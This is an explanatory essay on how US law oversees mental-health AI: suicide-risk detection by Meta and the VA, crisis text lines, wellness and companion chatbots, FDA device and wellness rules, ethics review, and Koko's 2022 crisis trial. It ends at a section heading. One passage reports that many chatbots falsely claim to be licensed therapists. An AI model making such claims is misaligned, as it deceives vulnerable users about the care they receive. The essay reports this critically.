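# Mental-health AI outside binding oversight: apps, platforms and suicide-prevention tools

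## What are these tools, and what would binding oversight of them consist of?

Mental-health AI is software that estimates whether a person is at risk of suicide or holds conversations with people in distress. Hospitals, social media companies, crisis text lines, meditation apps and chatbot makers all use it. The law treats these organizations very differently. A US hospital that searches patient records for signs of suicide risk must comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. An ethics committee usually has to approve its research on patients, and its doctors must follow the rules of their profession. A social media company that searches its users' posts for the same signs usually faces none of these constraints, although its conclusions can lead police to visit a user's home.

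The legal scholar Mason Marks named the two activities in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019). He called the hospital's work medical suicide prediction, which infers risk from patient records inside health care. Social suicide prediction infers it outside health care, from posts, messages, purchases, phone apps and other consumer data. Marks objected to the social kind partly on privacy grounds, but also because companies keep their methods as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot tell whether they work. Developers of medical tools publish theirs in peer-reviewed journals. Marks wrote that several federal agencies had some authority over the consumer side but had so far taken little or no interest in suicide predictions.

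The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run a medical suicide-prediction program, REACH VET, across its health system since 2017, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Veteran Suicide* (2022). Each month the model scans veterans' health records for 61 variables, including recent suicide attempts, emergency-room visits, and certain prescriptions and diagnoses, and identifies the 0.1% of patients at highest estimated risk, Government Executive (2025) reported. Coordinators at VA medical centers then contact those veterans and offer support. The department's funding law for fiscal 2026 encourages it to use predictive modeling for suicide prevention, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

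The VA has also analyzed veterans' social media activity. Marks points out that medical rules still apply when a doctor or hospital makes a prediction from social data. Legally, then, who makes the prediction matters more than what data they use. Marks's scheme predates today's chatbots, but this distinction helps classify them. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts has disclosed them outright, so the company doesn't need to infer them from shopping habits. Like a platform, however, the company is outside health care, and for legal purposes its chatbot belongs on the social side of the scheme.

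### Five kinds of tool

Marks wrote mainly about risk detection on platforms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses software to find and rank posts that suggest someone may be suicidal. According to Meta's *Suicide prevention* page, trained staff review these posts and alert emergency services when they judge the danger imminent. Police or other first responders then make a wellness check, a visit to the person reported to be at risk. Meta (2026) counted more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in the previous year.

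A text-based crisis service differs in that the person has asked for help. At Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit, an algorithm sorts incoming texts by risk, and people at high risk reach a counselor in less than a minute on average. The counselors are trained volunteers. Clinical supervisors oversee every conversation, and only they decide whether to call 911. Crisis Text Line's *Your Safety is Our Highest Priority* says this happens in under 1% of conversations. The service cannot locate a texter, so it gives the phone number to the local emergency center. Still, Crisis Text Line had reported sending first responders more than 11,500 times by the time Marks discussed its record in *Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Prediction*.

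Wellness apps offer meditation, mood tracking or exercises for stress, and many now include a chatbot. Headspace, a meditation company, has one called Ebb for its adult subscribers. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* studied 393,969 members who had used it. In *Meet Ebb*, Headspace tells users that Ebb provides no clinical services and that no human monitors it in real time. Headspace says that when the software detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it displays a message that urges the user to contact emergency services and lists resources by country.

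A companion chatbot is built for an ongoing social or emotional relationship with its user. California's 2025 statute covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs," as quoted by Built In, and excludes customer-service bots and productivity tools. Inflection AI's Pi is an example of a companion chatbot. It has a crisis protocol, which is a set procedure for responding when its software detects suicidal content. The chatbot acknowledges the user's distress, encourages the user to seek support and points to local crisis resources, according to Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025).

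General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are not sold for mental health, but many people use them for it. About three in ten young adults turn to AI chatbots or apps for mental health support, according to a March 2026 poll cited in *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families. ChatGPT shows helpline numbers in a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a further feature, available since May 2026, that lets adult users name a trusted contact in advance. If OpenAI's monitoring software detects a serious sign of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that the contact may be notified. A small team of reviewers then decides whether to notify the contact, aiming to do so in under an hour. The contact receives a short notice that includes none of the conversation.

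The five kinds of tools increasingly overlap. Meta, for example, puts a general-purpose chatbot, Meta AI, inside its platforms. Meta now alerts supervising parents when a teenager's chats with the chatbot suggest a risk of self-harm, and is building a way to call emergency services about conversations with adults as well as teenagers. Across the tools, the response to a warning sign ranges from a message on the screen to officers at the user's door. A clinical supervisor decides on the response at Crisis Text Line, and a reviewer working for the company decides at Meta and OpenAI, while Ebb's software displays its message automatically.

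### Four kinds of oversight and what triggers them

Binding oversight means a duty set by law that a body outside the company can enforce. Health care has four main kinds that matter for these tools, and whether each applies depends on a different fact.

Whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device depends on the product's purpose. A device maker may have to notify the agency before sale, follow quality and labeling rules, and report problems afterwards. The legal definition covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions," or in their treatment or prevention, and the maker's own claims are the main evidence of that intent. Under *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA's policy on low-risk lifestyle products, a maker that says its app helps treat an anxiety disorder is making a medical claim, while one that says its app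 tracks sleep, work and exercise, which as part of a healthy lifestyle "may help living well with anxiety," is making a wellness claim. The FDA does not intend to examine a low-risk app sold with the wellness claim, even though it could run much the same code as one sold with the medical claim.

Whether research needs ethics review depends largely on who pays for it. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve a study before it starts. The board normally requires researchers to explain the purpose, procedures and risks to participants and get their consent, but it can waive consent for some studies of minimal risk. The Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?*, one agency's copy of the rule, covers research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a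 federal agency. A company that experiments on its own users with its own money generally falls outside the Common Rule, though other rules may apply, such as the FDA's regulations for studies of medical products.

Coverage inside health care is patchier than Marks's summary suggests. Much of the work on suicide prediction reuses old patient records, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) notes that such secondary research is exempt from the Common Rule where HIPAA's privacy rule already governs the records. HIPAA still generally requires either each patient's authorization or a waiver from an IRB or an equivalent privacy board. Marks's contrast between health care and platforms therefore holds, but part of it rests on HIPAA rather than the law Marks names.

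The confidentiality of records depends on who holds them. HIPAA limits how health information may be shared, requires its holders to secure it, and gives patients rights over it. The law applies to health care providers, health plans and the clearinghouses that process their data, along with the "business associates" that handle health information for them. Any other organization "does not have to comply with the HIPAA Rules," according to HHS, the federal health department. The sensitivity of the information does not affect whether HIPAA applies. A provider is covered only if it sends information electronically for certain standard transactions, so a therapist who never does this may not be covered. A software company that processes patient messages for a hospital is covered, but it may not be when it sells the same software directly to consumers.

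Professional licensing depends on who gives the care. States license doctors, psychologists and other clinicians, and a state board can investigate a clinician and revoke the license. Licensing is also one of the main ways medical ethics acquires legal force. Because licenses are issued to people, a board has no license to revoke when software gives the care. Users saw the effect in April 2026, when two mental-health apps that Common Sense Media was testing disappeared from app stores without notice to users or referral to other care. Earkick disappeared from Apple's App Store and Youper from both major stores. Together they had reported more than 3 million users. A therapist who dropped patients like that would risk a malpractice suit and a board investigation.

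Common Sense Media's conclusion that such apps face no licensing requirements, no malpractice liability and no minimum safety standards is too sweeping as a description of the whole country in 2026. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* reports that state legislatures spent their 2025 and 2026 sessions writing rules for chatbots, with suicide and self-harm a main focus. The point about abandonment is stronger, since a rule on what a chatbot must do when a user mentions suicide does not oblige the company to stay in business or to find its users another source of help.

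### How the same risk loses its oversight

Suppose a woman tells her psychologist, in a message sent through a hospital's website, that she does not want to be alive anymore. HIPAA requires the hospital to keep the message confidential, and the psychologist could lose their license for reading it and ignoring it. If the hospital wants to use a federal grant to test a new way of answering such messages, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve the test first. If the hospital buys software to diagnose or treat her depression, the FDA can regulate that software because it has a medical purpose.

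Suppose she sends the same words to a companion chatbot instead. The maker sells companionship and makes no medical claim, so the product is probably not a device. The company pays for its own experiments and holds her message as a consumer business, and no clinician is involved. All four triggers are missing. She is in the same danger as before, and a bad answer could do the same harm. She may be worse off in one respect, because nobody who knows her history will read her message.

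Each trigger was a reasonable proxy for risk when people in crisis mostly talked to clinicians and studying them required a university or a hospital. The triggers also work independently, so "unregulated" is an imprecise word for what happens outside health care. A university team that uses a federal grant to study private messages on a platform will normally need IRB review, even though HIPAA does not cover the messages. A wellness company that contracts with a health plan may have HIPAA duties for customers who come through the plan but none for people who downloaded the app themselves. Under general consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive the public, whatever their line of business. Marks's two categories are still a good first guide to a tool's regulatory status, but determining its maker's duties requires checking the four facts separately.

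### Binding rules and voluntary ones

Companies outside health care do seek advice. Meta consults an AI Wellbeing Expert Council and a Suicide and Self-Harm Advisory Group, and it asked more than 75 clinicians to judge Meta AI's answers to hundreds of prompts from teenagers. OpenAI has an expert council on well-being and a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries. Headspace publishes its own principles for AI, which include member safety. These measures may well improve the products, but they are voluntary, and an advisory council cannot fine the company or take its product off the market.

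Internal ethics review has the same weakness. When Marks studied Facebook's suicide-detection system, the company had an internal ethics board but chose which projects the board reviewed, whereas researchers at a hospital or university had to have IRB approval. A regulator's document can also be nonbinding. The FDA's wellness policy is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" at the top of its pages. It describes where the FDA does not plan to enforce the underlying statute, which is binding, a practice known as enforcement discretion.

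Some apps fall between binding oversight and no accountability at all. Common Sense Media also tested Alongside and Sonar, two apps that school districts buy for their students. When its researchers simulated a crisis, a real person phoned the test student's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes. Districts can cancel their contracts with these companies, which is more accountability than most app users can count on, but it protects only students whose district has bought the app.

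A binding rule can also require less than a company does voluntarily. OpenAI's use of human reviewers goes further than the crisis referral that California requires of companion chatbots. But a company can drop a voluntary measure if it changes its mind. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that in December 2024 Character.AI, a companion chatbot company then facing its second lawsuit, announced a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide prevention line when its software detected talk of suicide or self-harm. California had no companion-chatbot statute at the time, so the company could have withdrawn the pop-up without breaking one. Pi's protocol, a year later, provides for much the same referral, but Inflection AI cites the state code as the reason for it. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, an operator that stops maintaining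 such a protocol must keep its companion chatbot from engaging with users at all.

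## Why do US medical device rules seldom reach mental-health apps and chatbots?

A chatbot that coaches people through low moods can be a medical device that needs the FDA's permission to go on sale, a device that the FDA leaves alone, or no device at all. Its maker has a lot of influence over which category it falls into. Most mental-health apps are outside the FDA's supervision. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for its outside advisers, cited estimates of tens of thousands of mental-health apps and described most of the commercial products as consumer wellness apps that the agency had neither reviewed nor authorized. The agency had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices.

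### The statute and the maker's intent

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect "the structure or any function of the body" by something other than chemical action. Read alone, the second phrase is broad enough that it might cover a breathing app that slows the pulse.

Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act excluded software that its maker intends to support "a healthy lifestyle" and that has nothing to do with diagnosing, preventing or treating an illness. The exclusion covers an app that encourages daily walks for general fitness, but not one that offers the same walks as a treatment for depression.

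Under its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), the FDA applies its software rules to each function separately, on any platform. A meditation app could therefore contain one device function, such as a questionnaire that screens for depression, while the rest is unregulated. The same is true in principle of a general-purpose chatbot, though its functions are much harder to separate.

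Whether an app counts as a medical device therefore depends on how the FDA establishes what its maker intends. The federal regulation, reproduced in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, looks to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. The FDA can infer that intent from what they say about the product, from its design, and from the circumstances in which they distribute it. For example, a maker's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises can show intent. For a device already lawfully on the market, however, knowing that health care providers use it for something new is not enough by itself to establish that the maker intends the new use.

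When the FDA revised this regulation in 2021, companies asked it to count only their promotional claims as evidence of intended use. The agency refused, answering, "Nothing in the statute requires the narrow scope," as quoted in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's report *FDA finalizes long awaited intended use rule*. The FDA also kept a product's design on the list of evidence, so a disclaimer does not settle a product's intended use. A company that writes "not a medical device" on its home page but builds its chatbot to deliver a twelve-week course of therapy for depression has given the FDA conflicting evidence.

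In practice, the FDA still judges a product's purpose mainly by what its maker claims. Claims are public and easy to quote, whereas the FDA would have to investigate a product to build a case from its design. The design of a general-purpose chatbot is also weak evidence of any one purpose, since its maker built it to talk about nearly anything. The FDA organized its policy on wellness products around claims as well.

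### What a wellness app may claim

The FDA's general wellness policy, revised in January 2026, covers low-risk products intended by their makers only for general wellness. The simplest way to qualify is to mention no disease. A maker may say that its product helps with relaxation, stress, sleep, self-esteem, concentration, weight, fitness or sexual function.

A maker may also name a disease if the claim concerns a healthy lifestyle and the link between that lifestyle and the disease is generally accepted, as shown by peer-reviewed publications or official statements from professional bodies. The FDA specifies the wording that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic condition or "may help living well with" it. One permitted example is a relaxation app that its maker presents as part of living well with migraine. None of the FDA's examples mentions depression, but a careful company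 could probably write an acceptable claim that does.

The FDA regulates neither of these two kinds of claim, but for different legal reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, software that promotes a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to disease falls outside the statutory definition of a device. The FDA therefore has no device authority over it, and only Congress could change that. Software that ties a healthy lifestyle to a disease falls under enforcement discretion, which the FDA could withdraw.

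The FDA policy's low-risk requirement describes only physical dangers, although it might seem the natural place to address suicide. The test asks whether a product is invasive, is implanted, or involves "an intervention or technology that may pose a risk" without specific regulatory controls, such as the risks from lasers or radiation. The policy's examples of products that fail are tanning lamps, implants, skin lasers, a device that stimulates the brain with electricity, and a fitness product that draws blood. None of the policy's examples is a chatbot.

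A cautious reader could still conclude that a therapy-like chatbot does not qualify as a wellness product, because a conversation is a kind of intervention and a bad one can make a crisis worse. The FDA also recommends that makers consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate software that delivers behavioral therapy. Another passage in the policy excludes products whose user interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or offers treatment guidance. If that applied to chatbots, a chatbot's answers could disqualify it regardless of how it was advertised. But the passage probably does not cover chatbots, because it appears in a discussion of sensors that estimate things like blood pressure, and applying it to every product would contradict the migraine example.

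A company that qualifies also avoids the device maker's duty to report certain injuries and malfunctions, so the FDA may never learn that its chatbot responded badly to a suicidal user. Consumers are unlikely to see the policy's warning that including a product under it "does not establish that it has been shown to be safe" or effective.

### Devices that the FDA leaves alone

The FDA's enforcement discretion extends well beyond wellness claims. The agency publishes a list of software that may meet the definition of a device but which it does not intend to regulate, because it considers the risk to the public lower. The list includes software that gives people with diagnosed depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or obsessive compulsive disorder a "Skill of the Day," a coping technique to use when their anxiety rises. It also includes messages for people trying to stop an addiction,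 apps that alert first responders, and checklists that turn a user's symptoms into a list of possible conditions.

In *Step 7*, part of an online questionnaire for software makers, the FDA says it intends to leave alone software that supplements professional care by coaching patients "without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions." It intends to regulate software that analyzes an individual patient's information and gives specific outputs or directives for treating a disease.

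The line between coaching and suggesting treatment based on one patient's information is reasonably clear for an app that shows everyone the same breathing exercise. It is much less clear for a chatbot that writes each reply in response to the user. The chatbot might explain a coping skill, ask about the user's week, and then recommend a change in how they deal with a particular fear. At some point in that conversation, it has moved from coaching to suggesting treatment. The maker has no fixed list of content to check beforehand, and the same product could give one user only coaching and another a treatment suggestion.

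### One chatbot with three descriptions

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that teaches coping skills, such as noticing a harsh thought and testing it against the evidence. It is trying out three app store descriptions for the same software. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a presentation by an official of the FDA's digital health center, gives three sample apps that closely match these descriptions.

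| The maker's description | Probable legal status | The FDA's closest example | Review before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Supports emotional balance" | Not a device | An app with daily motivational tips to reduce stress | None |
| "Helps people with diagnosed depression practice skills" | A device under enforcement discretion | An app with a "Skill of the Day" for patients with diagnosed anxiety | None at present |
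| "Treats depression" | A device that the FDA actively regulates | Computerized behavioral therapy that accompanies a clinician's care | Required |

The claim "supports emotional balance" names no disease and resembles the permitted claims about stress. If nothing in the chatbot's design contradicts that claim, the chatbot falls under the exclusion Congress wrote in 2016, and the company can start selling it immediately.

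"Helps people with diagnosed depression practice skills" ties the chatbot to a disease, so the company can no longer rely on that exclusion. The claim also has no link to a healthy lifestyle, so it isn't a standard wellness claim. The chatbot is now probably a device, but the FDA would likely not enforce device rules against it if it stays with general coaching, because it closely resembles the "Skill of the Day". This is the least secure of the options because the company has acknowledged that its users are ill and depends on a policy that the FDA can withdraw.

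An app that claims to treat depression is subject to the full set of device rules. The FDA reviews devices by three routes. A company can seek 510(k) clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low or moderate, it can use the De Novo procedure to ask the FDA to create a new category. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparable device. The existing category for behavioral therapy software is for patients already in a clinician's care, so a chatbot meant to replace the therapist would probably need its own category.

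The company would also need clinical evidence. People in mental-health trials often improve on a placebo, so the FDA typically sees randomized trials that compare the product with a sham app that looks and feels the same but lacks the therapeutic element. A sham chatbot would have to hold the user's interest for weeks without helping. Most mental-health devices the FDA has authorized are available only by prescription.

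A person with depression could find the chatbot under any of these descriptions and have the same conversation with it. The description that costs the company least also gives that person the least information about what the software does.

### The advisory committee of November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts who advise the agency but do not make its decisions, to consider the hardest version of this product, a chatbot that claims to treat depression. The committee's chair, the physician Ami Bhatt, began by ruling out discussion of broadly available generative AI tools, according to the meeting minutes, the FDA's *Brief Summary* (2025). This excluded ChatGPT and most of the chatbots that people in distress were using.

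Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device center, told the committee that the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. None was a generative AI product for mental-health conditions, and the FDA's briefing paper said more broadly that none was authorized for any mental-health use. This had apparently not changed by the following autumn. After the FDA returned to the subject in August 2026, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

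The hypothetical patient had been diagnosed with major depressive disorder, was often tearful under growing stress, and had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software. The product was a chatbot built on a large language model that imitated conversation with a human therapist. A clinician would prescribe it to adults aged 22 and over who were not in therapy, to use alone at home.

Members of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee saw benefits in the chatbot, especially for patients in rural areas and other places with few therapists. They also worried that it would miss or misread signs that a patient might come to harm, give unsafe advice, or change its behavior as the underlying model changed. They wanted trials to report how often the chatbot failed to detect a safety problem and to compare it with something better than a waiting list. In the FDA's *24 Hour Summary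 of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members also suggested that a clinician examine the patient before prescribing it, that the clinician and patient agree on a plan in case symptoms worsened, and that the app have a single button for reaching emergency help.

The FDA then asked about versions of the chatbot with progressively fewer safeguards, first one sold over the counter to people with a diagnosis, then one that diagnosed and treated depression in people who had never seen a clinician, and finally one that handled several conditions related to sadness. Members considered each of these much riskier than the prescription version. They pointed out that diagnosis involves ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, which they thought the AI systems of the time could not do reliably. They would consider over-the-counter use only for mild depression,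 and only with evidence that the product worked as well as it did under supervision.

For patients aged 21 and under, the members wanted large pediatric trials, continuous clinician oversight, and designs suited to each stage of development. They were strongly uncomfortable with over-the-counter or autonomous use at that age. They also feared a two-tier system in which children from underserved communities would get software while others saw a human therapist.

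The committee hesitated over a prescription chatbot for adults that would first go through clinical trials, but a company could offer the public much the same conversation, with no trial and no clinician, by calling it support for emotional balance. The members noticed this and asked the FDA for precise definitions separating therapy from wellness.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, though many companies had expected draft guidance. According to the agency's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper proposes no policy change and does not address whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what it discusses. The paper contains 26 questions for the public, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026).

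The paper covers all generative AI devices, not only those for mental health. It rates the risk of a software function on two scales. The first runs from giving information to taking action without a human, and the second measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A chatbot that treats depression would presumably rank high on the second scale, even if it only talked, because it could miss a suicidal patient. If it could also contact emergency services on its own, it would rank higher on the first scale too.

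The FDA also concedes that generative AI is hard to test. Its usual method is to try software on a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs, but the range of possibilities with generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical," the agency wrote in a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). It therefore asks about evaluating a product's competencies instead, and about accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. Some of a therapy chatbot's failures would then be discovered among patients rather than in a trial, so patients' safety would depend heavily on how quickly the maker detected them and what it was then required to do.

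Most companies build their products on a language model that another company developed and may update at any time. The FDA would evaluate the finished device and hold its maker responsible. Model developers could voluntarily file technical information with the agency for device makers to cite, but filing it would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). OpenAI or another developer could therefore help a dozen therapy companies through review without making its own general-purpose chatbot a device.

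In its discussion paper, the FDA does not say which generative AI products are devices. It acknowledges that people use such software in health care for many purposes, "some or all of which may not be functions that are the focus" of its device oversight (quoted in Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026), but gives no examples of either kind. The paper may eventually change what a company has to prove once it claims to treat depression, but it does not address the choice between the three descriptions.

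The comment period closed on October 19. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A spokesperson for the federal health department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, but didn't give a date. The FDA's record on AI in general suggests a long wait. The agency published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and its main guidance years after that. But it approved some companies' plans for updating their AI before that guidance existed, so the first real policy on therapy chatbots could come from a decision about a single product.

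### Should use count for more than the label?

Speakers at the November 2025 meeting repeatedly made the case for looking past labels. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a gray area of products that companies market one way but people use as mental-health tools. According to the FDA's minutes, Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, argued that the distinction between wellness tools and mental-health devices is flawed because a vulnerable person can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Sneha Dave, who runs the advocacy group Generation Patient, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because many young people with chronic illnesses already rely on them for support. The research institute Data & Society and a May 2026 essay from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center have also argued that actual use should count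 for more than labels.

Zuckerman's point is hard to dispute. A company states a product's purpose once, when it writes the label, but a user's condition can change. Someone may download an app for stress in March and be suicidal by June, and the app's legal status will be the same.

Thomas Hull, a clinical psychologist at Slingshot AI, defended the present system. His company makes Ash, a consumer app for stress and relationship problems. He argued that well-designed products like it offer meaningful benefits at low risk and that the FDA's existing policies already address the main dangers. Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them and that they should combine it with professional care. But Hull has a commercial interest in this position, and reminders are a weak safeguard. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association, speaking about alerts in general, told the same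 meeting that people often ignore frequent ones. The magazine Reason, which sells no wellness app, shares Hull's basic worry and has argued that device rules would suppress useful products.

Part of this disagreement is about enforcement, because the law already lets the FDA look beyond the label. The regulation on intended use lists a product's design and known use as evidence. If a company's own records showed that thousands of its "wellness" users had depression, and its designers had built exercises for them, the FDA could argue, without a new statute, that the company intended to treat depression. The argument might be simpler for chatbots that falsely claim to be licensed therapists, as two academics, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, told the committee many do. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's statement counts as a claim by its maker, but a company that knows about such statements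 and leaves them in place would have difficulty disowning them.

Both the definition of a device and the 2016 exclusion depend on what software is "intended" for, so use matters only as evidence of intent. Congress would probably have to change the law for use alone to decide whether software counts as a device. Such a rule would also need a threshold, because some people use general-purpose chatbots, search engines and private diaries to cope with depression. If any such use were enough, the FDA would have to review most consumer software. If the test were heavy use that the maker knows about, it would apply to ChatGPT sooner than to a small app whose developer collects no data on its users. A workable rule might instead cover particular functions, such as a structured course of therapy or an assessment of suicide risk, whatever the company calls them.

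Woebot's closure is the usual example of how expensive it can be to seek FDA approval. Woebot Health shut down the app, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, on June 30, 2025. The chatbot used replies that the company's staff had written in advance. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, told the news outlet STAT that it closed the app largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. The rise of large language models, for which the agency had no settled approach, added to the problem.

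This is one founder's explanation, and young companies fail for many reasons, but it fits what other small companies told the FDA. The chief executive of Kintsugi, which was developing software to screen for depression from a person's voice, complained to the committee about long regulatory cycles and uncertainty over who would pay for the product afterwards. Woebot's closure also shows a problem with regulating only companies that make medical claims. Its users could turn to general-purpose chatbots, whose makers had not sought authorization and whose replies nobody had written in advance.

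Lighter rules for everyone would remove that imbalance, but they would also remove a reason to do research. Before the current chatbots existed, Lee (2018) urged the FDA to oversee psychiatric software actively so that developers would have to produce clinical studies. A company that can sell its app without a trial has little reason to pay for one, particularly if the result might be disappointing. Approval does bring one commercial reward. Medicare began paying for authorized behavioral therapy devices in 2025, as Guerrieri noted in the same presentation. This is worth much more to a company that sells through doctors than to one that charges users a monthly subscription.

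Even people who want more oversight disagree about its form. Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher whose team built a therapy chatbot called Therabot, warned the committee against rigid rules that tie each product to one diagnosis or require a prescription, since many patients have several conditions. He preferred purpose-built systems with human oversight and structured monitoring after release. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted rigorous trials first, and feared that companies would use FDA authorization to defend themselves against injured users' claims for compensation. Wright made a smaller proposal that would not require resolving these disagreements: a public list of the mental-health tools that the FDA has cleared, to help patients and clinicians distinguish them from products on the market only because the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules.

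## Why can companies test interventions on people in distress without ethics review?

Some makers of mental-health tools run trials even though no regulator requires them to. In August and September 2022, Koko, an online peer-support service that began as a company and is now a nonprofit, ran one on 374 people aged 18 to 25 whose social media posts suggested they were in crisis. Koko randomly gave each person either a hotline number or a one-minute exercise, then asked how they felt ten minutes later. It treated their acceptance of its terms of service as consent. A hospital running the same trial on a federal grant would normally have needed IRB approval first. Koko did not need it because the Common Rule covers only some research on people.

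### How the Common Rule applies

A study needs IRB review under the Common Rule only if a federal agency is involved, the work counts as research, the people in it count as human subjects, and no exemption applies. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, examined how these conditions apply to health apps in *There Oughta Be a Law* (2020).

Sixteen federal departments and agencies had adopted the current version of the rule by October 2019. It usually applies to a study because federal money supports that particular study, so a university with hundreds of federal grants can still run a privately funded trial outside the rule. Universities rarely do. Historically, between 74% and 90% of institutions promised the government that they would apply the rule to all their research, whoever paid for it, and almost all have policies that require review. In 2015 federal agencies proposed requiring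 all clinical trials to follow the rule at institutions that receive federal money for research on people, but they dropped this from the final rule in 2017. The proposal would not have covered a company that takes no such money.

The eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." A meditation company that tests two reminders to see which keeps more subscribers is probably not doing research in this sense, because it is learning about its own product. The same test probably would be research if the company designed it to find out what helps lonely people in general. Companies can run both kinds of test with the same software, and outsiders usually can't tell what the designers intended. Publishing the results suggests a wider purpose but doesn't prove it.

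A person becomes a human subject when a researcher either gathers information by intervening in their life or interacting with them, or obtains private information that readily reveals who they are. Anonymity matters only in the second case. If a researcher sends someone an exercise and records the answers, that person is a human subject even if nobody learns their name. But if another researcher later receives the answers with the identities removed, the people who gave them are not that researcher's subjects. Much of the argument over Koko is about this difference.

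The exemptions cover several kinds of study that regulators consider low-risk, such as many anonymous surveys. The one closest to Koko's test is for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults, which must be brief, painless, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. Participants must agree in advance to both the intervention and the data collection. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under noisy conditions and deciding how to divide a small sum of cash. Koko's exercise was brief, but an IRB might have doubted that an exercise for people who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts was benign, or that clicking through terms of service counted as the agreement the exemption requires.

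When a study meets all the conditions, its review board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest cannot take part in the review. The board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and, where appropriate, that someone will monitor the data for signs of harm. It must also confirm that the study includes extra safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. Suicidal people are not among the regulation's examples of such people, but the list is open-ended. If the board refuses approval, the institution's managers cannot overrule it.

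Federal enforcement is rare even where the rule applies. The responsible office at HHS closed 15 compliance evaluations in 2016, one in 2017, one in 2018 and two in 2019 by the time Meyer wrote. Most of the protection comes from the review boards, which see a study before anyone has enrolled and can still change it.

### The FDA's research rules, and a few states

The FDA has its own research regulations, which apply no matter who pays for the research. According to *Unregulated Health Research Using Mobile Devices* (2020), by Mark Rothstein and colleagues, they cover research done "in anticipation of a submission to the FDA" for approval of a drug or device. A company therefore needs IRB approval if it tests a chatbot to get the FDA's permission to sell it as a treatment for depression.

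When a company sells a chatbot as support for emotional balance, that wording generally keeps the product out of FDA review and experiments with it out of ethics review. This gives companies an odd incentive to avoid medical claims. A company that wants to prove its product treats an illness takes on duties to the people in its trials, while a competitor that makes no medical claim can experiment on its customers indefinitely.

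A few states go further than federal law. A 2002 Maryland statute requires anyone who does research on human subjects there to follow the federal regulations, whether or not federal money is involved. The statute keeps the federal definitions, which Koko's 2022 test would probably have met, since Koko gave people an exercise and recorded their answers. Virginia has its own requirements for consent and committee review, which apply only to research that federal rules don't already cover. It is less clear whether a state can enforce such a law against an organization elsewhere that reaches its residents through social media. Most states have no general law of this kind.

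Apple's App Store guidelines, which Meyer cites, require apps that conduct health research on people to obtain consent and approval from an independent ethics board, a stricter rule than most legislatures have set. But the rule is a contract term that Apple can enforce, ignore or rewrite. It also covers only apps in Apple's store, and Koko has reached many of its users through messaging services and web browsers.

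### The crisis exercise of 2022

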